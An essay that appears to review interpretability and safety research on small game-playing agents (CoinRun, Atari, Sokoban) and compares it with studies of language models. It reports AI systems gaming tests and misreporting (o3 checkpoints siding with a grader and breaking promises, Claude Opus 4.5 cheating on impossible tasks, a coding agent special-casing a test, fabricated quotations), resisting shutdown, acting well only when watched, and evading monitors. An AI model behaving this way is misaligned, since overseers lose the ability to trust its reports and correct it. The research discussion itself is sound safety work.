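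The two methods agreed less well later in training. By the end, susceptibilities singled out directions in only 2 of 97 networks, compared with 80 of 101 earlier. Yet the directions singled out earlier were still harder to steer. Elliott and colleagues don't know why. The small agent was useful here because they could try every starting position and calculate regret exactly, so poor sampling of the game is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

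This is good evidence that one method can be adapted to both kinds of network. It doesn't show that success on the mouse predicts success on a language model, because the researchers did not compare the two. Timaeus had already applied susceptibilities to a language model with 1.4 billion parameters by April 2026, the month before the mouse paper appeared, so the work on the language model did not depend on that paper.

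Elliott and colleagues propose using their version to study how language models change when developers train them on human feedback. They have not tried it yet, and the amount of compute it needs is an obstacle. Evaluating each altered copy of an ordinary language model takes little more than one run over some text. To estimate regret, researchers have to let each copy act and score the results, so they will need a substitute that takes less compute before they can use the method on large models.

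## Whether small agents give false reassurance: CoinRun and Atari

A small agent gives false reassurance when a clean result makes researchers more confident than they should be. They can misinterpret the agent, for example by concluding that it follows the ball in Pong when it follows the opponent's paddle. They can also interpret the agent correctly, then trust the same method on a language model, where it fails without anyone noticing. Experiments on the agent can expose a misinterpretation, but researchers can only find out whether the method works on language models by testing it on them.

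### Pictures of what an Atari agent attends to

A saliency map shows which parts of a game's picture affect an agent's decision. For *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Sam Greydanus and colleagues made such maps by blurring the picture around one point, running the network again and measuring how much its output changed. They repeated this at every fifth pixel. Before a policy network gives out probabilities, it computes a score for each action. If u is the list of scores for the original picture and u′ the list for the blurred one, the saliency of the point is

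S = ½ ‖u − u′‖²,

or half the sum of the squared changes. Suppose the scores for up, down and stay are 2, 1 and 0.5. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1.6 and 0.5, then S is ½ × (1² + 0.6²) = 0.68. If blurring an empty corner only changes the second score to 1.1, S is 0.005. The ball will be bright on the map and the corner dark. The team made a second map in the same way for the agent's value estimate.

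The maps changed the researchers' minds about how their agents played. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, they had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, little on the map was bright except the agent's own paddle. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, they saw the agent switch abruptly into a "tunneling mode", in which one part of the wall became bright and stayed bright until the agent had made a hole there.

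They also tried the method on agents whose strategy they knew. They added pixels at the top of the screen that indicated an expert agent's most probable move, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. They also showed videos of both kinds to 31 students. Without the maps, 35.5% of the students picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy, and with the maps 58.1% did.

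The hints were an easy case because everything the agent needed was in one place and changed with every frame. The position of a ball is harder to hide, because these agents had a memory and the researchers blurred only the current frame. An agent could still work out from earlier frames where the ball was. If the ball is dark on the map, the agent may be ignoring it or may not need to see it again. In a blog post about the work, Greydanus called memory a major limitation of the technique.

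### Testing the explanations by changing the game

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers were using saliency maps. It found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of the 90 papers it surveyed. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three came with a further experiment. None of the eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues did. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

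One of the three exceptions was a simple and convincing check. The researchers suspected from their maps that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it.

Atrey and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind themselves, using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects freely. In Breakout, their agent's map was bright at a hole in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at holes. If so, the map should also have been bright at a hole somewhere else. But the pattern changed when they shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored them, even when they moved the ball and paddle to match. Anything the agent learned about holes may have applied only to a hole in one place.

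The second experiment used Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. The researchers altered the display in four ways, such as freezing the score or setting it to a random number every few steps. All four changed how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died early, so the score did affect its play. But the score's brightness changed over time in almost the same way as before. With the blurring method, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between −0.10 and −0.02. The map correctly showed that the agent used the score, but not when this would cause it to die early.

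Enemies in Amidar also seemed brighter when they were close, which suggested that the agent was watching out for them. Over 1,000 frames of play, the blurring method gave weak correlations between brightness and distance, from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies instead, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13.

Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses that they had formed by watching their own agents, which had no memory, so these experiments don't show that most of the 46 claims are false. But all three hypotheses had looked reasonable, and none held up. The researchers concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them.

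In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) found a problem with the blurring method's formula. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer, and made new maps. If a map reflects what the agent has learned, it should change a lot. In four Atari games, the maps from the 2017 formula depended little on the output layer's weights. The formula counts changes to every action's score, whether or not they affect the choice. In the Pong example above, raising all three scores by 1 would leave the probabilities unchanged, but S would be 1.5. When the researchers counted only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the learned weights. They also warn that tests with human viewers may measure only how convincing a map looks, and this concern applies to the survey of 31 students.

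The clearest misreading came from Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that scored well and had sensible-looking maps. When the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agents could no longer catch the ball, although the opponent was still playing as usual. The built-in opponent constantly follows the ball, so the agents had learned to place their own paddle by watching the opponent's. This fits the 2017 suspicion that a Pong agent had adapted too closely to its opponent, but the 2017 map had highlighted the agent's own paddle.

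Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut by building a different kind of agent, which chooses its moves with a decision tree that people can read. The tree uses named quantities such as the vertical distance between the ball and a paddle. The researchers then corrected the problem by removing the information about the opponent's position.

A high score can similarly mislead people into thinking an agent has learned an accurate model of its game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examines five agents that learn to simulate the game as part of their training. All five matched the published scores, but when the researchers ran a separate Pong player in the learned simulations, they saw errors in whether the ball was visible, how it moved and how the game responded to the player's actions.

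### What Hilton and colleagues found in CoinRun

Hilton and colleagues made maps of their CoinRun agent and also changed the network to test their explanation. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left of each level. The only reward is for a single coin at the far right, and touching any obstacle in between is fatal.

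The 2020 network had five convolutional layers and failed only about one level in 200. The researchers concentrated on the third layer, where they could recognise what the features responded to. They combined the layer's 32 channels into fewer features, then labelled each by looking at the parts of the screen that activated it most. One responded to coins, and others to buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

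They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the value estimate, which in CoinRun is roughly the probability of finishing the level. Their method, integrated gradients, raises all the layer's activations together from zero to their actual values and gives each activation credit for its share of the change along the way. If a is the list of activations and F(a) the resulting value estimate, the contribution of activation i is

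aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα.

The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the whole change in F. The researchers used them to explain some odd moments in play. In one, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin.

The researchers tested their labels by editing the next layer's weights so that the network ignored a feature. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed.

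| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly increased the failures it was meant to increase. Enemies can turn round, which probably explains the rise to 0.97%. But the edited network was only partly blind. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network ran into them in 32.2% of levels, far more often than the edited network did when they were visible. The edited network must therefore have had another way of detecting buzzsaws.

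Hilton and colleagues found a feature that responded to coins and showed that coins helped raise the value estimate in ordinary levels. They did not claim that the agent would pursue a coin placed elsewhere, and they reported no experiment in which they moved the coin or blinded the network to it.

The researchers had already noticed the ambiguity that later proved important. Some features contributed to the value estimate with an unexpected sign, and they suggested that this was because certain things always appear together, such as the coin and a long wall at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same result. It could also add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin.

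### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers also proposed a reason why they had found readable features. Their *diversity hypothesis* is that a network will usually develop readable features for one aspect of a game, such as its objects, if and only if that aspect varies enough during training. A network trained on the same few levels can memorise them instead of learning to detect buzzsaws in general. CoinRun's level generator varies the arrangement of objects, and the researchers could recognise features for objects in the network. The game's colour patterns and basic rules hardly vary, and the features that dealt with them were harder to understand.

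To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two networks for each number. Two researchers independently rated eight features of each network, without being shown how many levels it had trained on. The averages for four of the seven numbers were:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
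| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The networks trained on 100 levels completed over 99.9% of those levels. One such network's value estimate rose smoothly during play, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

The averages make this evidence look stronger than it is. In a network trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable, while the other judged only 8.75% so. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues called their hypothesis "highly unproven".

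CoinRun's training levels varied in layout, but the coin was always at the end, so training gave the network no incentive to value the coin separately from the end of the level.

### Moving the coin

The following year, Lee Sharkey thought of a way to separate the two. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels and tested them with the coin in random places. They reported the results in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper that introduced the cheese-seeking mouse. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They sometimes ran into the coin by accident.

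jbkjr (Jack Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) report in a footnote to *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* that they also ran Hilton's published network from 2020 in their modified game. It too ignored the coin, unless it happened to run into it, and went right to the end.

Someone who saw only the success rate could have missed this and thought the agent was partly interested in coins. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent, which the researchers used to estimate how often an agent would get the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. They thought the trained agent's small advantage might come from avoiding monsters and lava better. When they looked at its behaviour, they saw it continue right past the coin.

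More varied training reduced the problem. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, and these agents skipped the coin less often. A reader of the post noted that 2% was enough to cut this failure to about a third. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the original experiment and got the same result. It also found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level taught the agent to collect it wherever it was.

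Another game from Koch and colleagues shows why it can be hard to infer an object's role from ordinary play. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key always helped. When the researchers switched to twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. A researcher could have correctly found during training that keys raised the value estimate and still not known whether the agent treated them as a means or an end.

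### A second look inside the network

jbkjr and Langosco also used the 2020 tools on levels with a moved coin. The coin generally no longer made a positive contribution to the value estimate. Instead of one clear coin feature, they found several features that responded to coins, some of them in combination with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results "somewhat inconclusive". They learned more by following the value estimate through a single attempt at a level. It may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall at the end.

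Jacob Hilton, the 2020 study's main author, replied in the post's comments. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the experiments on its internals.

One was that jbkjr and Langosco had used the same modified levels to choose the most important features and to measure their contributions. Suppose that the coin feature adds 3 points to the value estimate in ordinary levels but only half a point in the modified levels, where the coin is elsewhere. If the tool displays only the few features that contribute most, it might omit the coin feature in the modified levels and show no contribution from coins, although there was a small one. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring their contributions on the modified ones.

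A real fall in the coin's contribution could also have two explanations. The early layers might respond less strongly to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers might give the same response less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both. The question resembles the dispute over whether channel 55 in the maze agent encodes a belief or a desire.

He also warned against reading too much into the pieces of screen used to label a feature. These show only the feature's strongest responses, so coins might appear in most of them even if the feature gives coins little weight. Finally, the modified levels came from a newer version of CoinRun, which lacks the small squares in the corner of the screen that indicate the agent's speed. Hilton's network had trained with those squares, so the new images differed from its training images more than the researchers may have realised. The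 missing squares may have affected the coin feature in particular, because it also responded to the square for horizontal speed.

In the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues looked directly at the value estimate, which avoided the problem of choosing features. They compared it across 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

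They also made the wall at the end permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. An agent that followed it would have stayed there, but this one ran straight through in all 114 cases. Training uses the value estimate to improve the policy, but the trained agent doesn't use it to choose actions. In this case, the value estimate had learned to substitute reaching the wall for the coin, while the policy had learned to move right.

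This limits what the 2020 analysis could show about the agent's goal. Most of the analysis explained the value estimate, and even a perfect explanation of that estimate might not have revealed the policy's goal. The edits tested the policy, but only on hazards.

### Whether the episode counts against small agents

Hilton and colleagues' main findings largely held up. The network detected buzzsaws and enemies with the features they had identified, and it responded to coins in ordinary levels. These findings do not show that the agent's goal was to get coins, but a reader could easily infer this because the researchers had named a coin feature, shown that it raised the value estimate, and confirmed similar claims about other features by editing the network.

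This is still a serious warning. A skilled team studied a small network that played one simple game, and their explanation did not reveal that the agent would ignore coins, the only thing it had been rewarded for getting. Their methods might have hinted at this if they had thought to blind the network to coins. If it had still finished almost every ordinary level, they would have had reason to suspect that it didn't need to see them.

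The episode also shows why small agents are useful for finding such mistakes. To test the published network, the researchers only had to change where the game put the coin. Training a new agent took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers knew exactly what the reward was, so they could tell that an agent running past the coin was not doing what its training was meant to teach. CoinRun also has so few kinds of object that someone could move or remove each in turn without suspecting any particular one. The coin experiment therefore supports using small agents to test interpretability methods, and counts against assuming that researchers understand an agent because they can interpret its features.

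### Comparable checks on language models

Researchers can also trust a method too much, as happened with saliency maps. The blurring method worked when researchers had planted hints on the screen, but this was poor evidence that it could explain an agent's ordinary play. Going from a small agent to a language model is a much larger step than going from planted hints to ordinary play.

A method that fails obviously is less dangerous than one that produces plausible explanations whether or not they are right. For example, Hilton and colleagues tried a technique that works well on image classifiers, in which a computer gradually adjusts an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. On the CoinRun network it produced only featureless clouds of colour, so it would not give anyone false reassurance.

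For language models, the closest equivalent to the planted hints is a model that researchers have deliberately given a hidden goal or a bad habit. In episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic explains that such models are partly meant for testing safety measures. Anthropic wants to try a measure on real examples of a failure before relying on it to prevent that failure. The audits of models with hidden behaviours test interpretability tools in the same way.

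Researchers can also apply Huber and colleagues' check to language models, since it doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. They can randomise some of a model's weights and see whether an interpretability method still gives the same explanation. Anthropic used a related control when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with randomly chosen features. These controls can expose a bad method, but a method that passes them may still be wrong about the model's goals.

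The closest equivalent to moving the coin in CoinRun is to change one part of a language model's situation and observe what it does. When Google DeepMind rewrote the shutdown instructions for Gemini, the model's apparent resistance disappeared. This result is harder to interpret than the CoinRun one because nobody knows exactly what goals Gemini learned in training, and a language model may also detect that it is being tested.

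EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with clearer answers. The nonprofit research group has assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 ways to cheat on them, so researchers can know what counts as cheating, much as they know where the coin is in CoinRun. The group wants to find out whether monitoring can reliably reveal when a model learns to cheat, and whether interpretability methods can stop it from learning to.

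But getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning was harder than the group had expected. It suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used don't readily generalise cheating from one coding problem to another. When it trained models on examples of cheating instead, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised much more readily, so the group plans to concentrate on those. Researchers will still have to check whether a method that catches cheating in GPT-OSS works on models that learn to cheat in a different way.

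## Whether small agents give early warning

Small agents would be worth studying if they showed a danger before larger systems did, even if no method carried over from games to language models. A result counts as an early warning if it shows a danger in a small agent that later appears in large models through a similar mechanism, and if it changes what people do. Goal misgeneralisation and learned planning are the obvious cases to test.

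### Goal misgeneralisation

In 2021, Koch, Langosco and colleagues showed that when the coin was moved, CoinRun agents ran past it to the end of the level. Hubinger and colleagues had described this kind of failure two years earlier, using their example of an imagined agent that might head for red things instead of doors. The first warning therefore came from an argument, and the CoinRun experiments later showed that such failures happen in real networks.

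Rohin Shah and colleagues found loosely similar behavior the next year in Gopher, a DeepMind language model. They gave it ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which it first had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?" But Gopher learned this habit from the examples in its prompt, not from reward, and asking one needless question hardly amounts to pursuing a goal.

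Good evidence from a frontier model did not come until July 2026. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They measured *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model represents its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They cite the coin agent as a precedent. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent whose goal is the coin behaves like one whose goal is the end of the level. Similarly, a model that aims to do what its developers intend behaves like a reward-seeker whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

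Koch and colleagues separated the two possibilities by moving the coin, and Højmark and colleagues did so by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on different invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

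| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly did what it thought the grader wanted, even though the documents always described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The researchers used training to plant beliefs about these preferences because a model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or think they were a test. When the researchers stated the preferences openly, one model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that.

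They also ran 14 coding evaluations in which the authorities disagreed about style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. They measured the gap between the two copies in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often a copy follows a given preference. The gap in the promise test grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. In the style tests, the average gap in the grader's favour also tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when neither authority was the grader, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to documents. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

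For both the CoinRun agents and o3, training cannot distinguish two aims that earn the same reward. But the remedy that worked in CoinRun may not work for o3. Moving the coin in a few training levels reduced the failure, because an agent that ran past the coin then lost reward. The CoinRun agents had no knowledge of a grader, whereas a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will score well on new tasks too, so varying the tasks would not lower its reward.

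The coin experiments changed what researchers studied. They led jbkjr and Langosco to re-examine a published network, and Højmark and colleagues still use them to explain the problem. It is much less clear that the experiments changed how any company trained a language model.

### Learned planning

Guez and colleagues reported in 2019 that a Sokoban agent played better when it had extra time to compute. In 2025, Anthropic's study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes provided good evidence that a language model represented a future step and used it. The small agents' lead was therefore six years, but it was less than a year counting only evidence from inside the networks, because Jenner's chess study and FAR AI's first Sokoban paper appeared in 2024. By 2025, some language models were also writing out plans in plain words before they answered, so researchers did not need to study activations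 to learn that these models could plan.

The similarity in mechanism is also limited. The Sokoban agent learned to plan from reward, whereas Claude may have learned to prepare a rhyme just by predicting human verse. Both can fairly be called "planning", but understanding how one works gives a researcher little help in finding or stopping the other.

The earlier findings of planning in small agents did not prepare people to find it in a language model, since Anthropic's researchers had expected their model not to plan its rhymes. Planning is a hazard only when a system plans towards a goal that people don't want, and nobody had shown that the Sokoban agent had such a goal.

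### Garriga-Alonso's change of mind

In November 2025, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had led the Sokoban work, published *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, which argues that developers are largely succeeding in making AI systems do what they intend. He said he was fairly but not fully convinced. He left his safety job that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

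His essay starts from the old fear that training on an imperfect measure would give an AI values that people don't share, or produce a mesa-optimiser with an arbitrary goal. He thought experience had contradicted this fear, because models became better at following their developers' intentions as the developers applied more reinforcement learning.

Garriga-Alonso also thought that published examples of dishonest models were weaker than they looked. In one experiment, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had a model act as a stock trader. The model received an insider tip while its colleagues pressed it for results, and it made the illegal trade. Garriga-Alonso read the colleagues' messages as a hint that the manager wanted the trade. The rate of illegal trading fell to nearly 0% when the standing instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100%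 when they strongly encouraged it. He thought the model was trying to work out what people wanted.

Cundy and Gleave trained a model against a probe that detected lies, and the share of lies fell from 25% to 5%. They did not update the probe during training, yet the model didn't learn to evade it. Garriga-Alonso had also seen less reward hacking than he expected, and it seemed to decline with each new release. Models usually admitted to it when asked. He found it telling that they wrote many bad ideas in their reasoning but never a plan to take over the world.

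He attributed their good behaviour mainly to human writing, from which a language model learns what people consider good and bad before it receives any reward. He had chosen to study Sokoban in 2023 partly because language models' goals seemed hard to probe, but by 2025 he thought that learning from human text made those goals less dangerous, even if nobody could read them.

Transformer reports another of his reasons, which is that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. He doesn't expect any one new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models are so expensive and improve so gradually.

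Readers of the essay answered with failures they had seen or read about. One cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even though its instructions told it not to write code just to pass particular tests and to say so if a task was infeasible. This is strong evidence against Garriga-Alonso's view, because the instructions covered this exact situation. Another reader had watched a coding agent add a special case to make its own test pass without fixing the fault.

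A third reader had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document, and it made them up. The reader thought the quotations were suspiciously close to what a user would want to see, and called this lying. Garriga-Alonso called it a reliability problem. When he repeated the request, the model found genuine quotations elsewhere on the web but did not mention that it couldn't read the file. He conceded that made-up quotations like these might be hard to eliminate and counted them as some evidence against his view. In September 2026, another reader commented that the essay had "not aged well".

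Three researchers quoted in Transformer raise a more general problem that applies to the essay, though they were not replying to it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger thinks the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, expects many methods to fail once models far exceed human ability, although basic techniques for supervising strong models have worked better than he expected. Leike shares part of Garriga-Alonso's optimism, since he thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve.

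If today's language models are too weak to show what superhuman ones will do, a Sokoban agent is much weaker evidence. This may partly explain why none of the reasons in Garriga-Alonso's essay comes from a game. His colleagues were still presenting the Sokoban network as proof that mesa-optimisers exist. Even if they were right, they had shown only that training can produce one. He now wanted to know whether training had produced anything dangerous in the systems people were using, so he looked at those.

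One person's change of mind doesn't show that he was right, or that the Sokoban work was a mistake. But few people had more reason to give weight to results from a small model organism, and he found the evidence from language models stronger. A research programme meant to warn people about language models is in difficulty if its founder would set its results aside after watching those models.

### What further reinforcement learning did to o3

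In the o3 study's training run, more reinforcement learning made the model more willing to side with its grader against its developers, whereas Garriga-Alonso claims that it makes models follow their developers better. He could reply that companies add safety training before they release a model. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because a reward-seeker may learn what the graders in safety training want and behave well while it expects a grader to be present.

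Their results also make it harder to rely on a model's written reasoning. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took the action that the grader favoured in 39 to 42%. So in at least some transcripts, a model took that action without writing about the grader.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open language model Olmo 3, which was well suited to it because its makers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project during a training course. Still, someone who had studied only Olmo 3 would have had no warning about o3, and even a smaller language model could look safe if reward-seeking appears only after a great deal of reinforcement learning or in very capable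 models.

Researchers are now trying to predict when such traits will spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it on several training procedures and models. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

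The basic idea resembles natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. If z measures how strongly an attempt at a task shows some trait, and w is how much more or less likely training makes that kind of attempt (with an average of 1), then the average level of the trait changes by

Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The first term is selection, which favours attempts with the trait if they earn more reward. The second is transmission, which covers changes in the trait itself. Suppose half of a model's attempts mention the grader, and training makes those attempts 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. The share that mention it then rises from 50% to 60%. The covariance is 0.1, which accounts for the whole rise.

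The paper tests this by tracking sparse autoencoder features in a language model as it learns to solve school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward helped predict whether it would become stronger or weaker, but the size and timing of the change varied between features.

*Physics of RL*, a post, uses a toy mathematical model to show why task variety might matter. On each attempt, the simulated AI either reasons about reward or doesn't, and it can eventually master every task either way. With a single task, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if it brings more success from the start, or if the AI gets better at it quickly enough to catch up. With many tasks, what the AI learns about pleasing the grader on one can help on the others. The less the AI is inclined to reason about reward at the start, the more varied the tasks must be before such reasoning dominates.

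The post describes its assumptions as unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task directly does not improve performance when the AI also reasons about reward. A commenter objected that reasoning about reward should have a downside, since an AI that already has the skill for a task gains little by also thinking about its grader. But if the prediction holds in practice, varied training would make this problem worse, even though it reduced the one in CoinRun.

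This mathematics doesn't require a large network, and researchers could measure selection in a maze agent. But a maze agent can't reason about a grader, so it can't show whether this trait spreads. *Physics of RL* therefore proposes experiments on simple language models, where researchers can set the relevant skills and then measure them.

### Hazards that a small agent might still show first

The best early warning from a game was probably about reward hacking. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent in a boat-racing game that circled, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. Large models now exploit faulty rewards in much the same sense. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) cite developers' reports of reward hacking in recent frontier models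 and note that some cases have caused real incidents.

Work on small agents also changed how people trained AI. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgements of short clips to train simulated robots and agents in Atari games, partly because good rewards are hard to write by hand. Developers later used this method to train language models. It is hard to say how much the boat example influenced this change.

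A small agent like the boat cannot warn about reward-seeking. Meinke, who also worked on the o3 study, points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) that the boat was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of what was scoring it. A language model can be reward-seeking without reward hacking. It may see a way to cheat on a programming test but solve the problem honestly because it suspects a grader would notice. It behaves well until it thinks nobody is checking. Meinke blames this kind of motive for an incident in which models hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face, something their training had surely never rewarded.

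Hazards that depend on knowing about graders, tests or people must therefore appear first in language models. Evaluation awareness, which Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, is another example. Small agents have a better chance of giving early warning of problems that come from the reward, the training procedure or the network's design.

Small agents are most likely to give early warning when network design changes. One reader of Garriga-Alonso's essay expected future models to be recurrent and to reason more in their activations and less in words, which would remove much of the written reasoning that Garriga-Alonso's optimism depended on. Garriga-Alonso called this a good objection but replied that, in his experience, recurrent networks were easier to interpret than language models, though he admitted he was biased. The Sokoban network is recurrent and plans entirely in its activations.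 If companies moved towards such designs, researchers could train small recurrent agents on harder and harder tasks, before anyone had built a large model of the same kind, and see when the agents' plans stopped being readable.

Small agents may also help researchers anticipate sudden changes during training. Elliott and colleagues could look for signs of a coming change in about a hundred mouse networks. Nobody can repeat a frontier training run a hundred times to learn which signs come before a change of goal. Researchers don't yet know whether the same signs appear in language models.

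Small language models are now strong competitors to game-playing agents for testing remedies. Hu and colleagues, who include Alex Turner, the supervisor of the maze project, propose a method for handling cheating that a monitor detects during training. They confine what the model learns from those attempts to a separate set of parameters, then delete those parameters. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this could also prevent kinds of cheating that the monitors had missed. Researchers still have to find out whether the method works at full scale, but they can try it on small language models without first having to transfer a result from a game.
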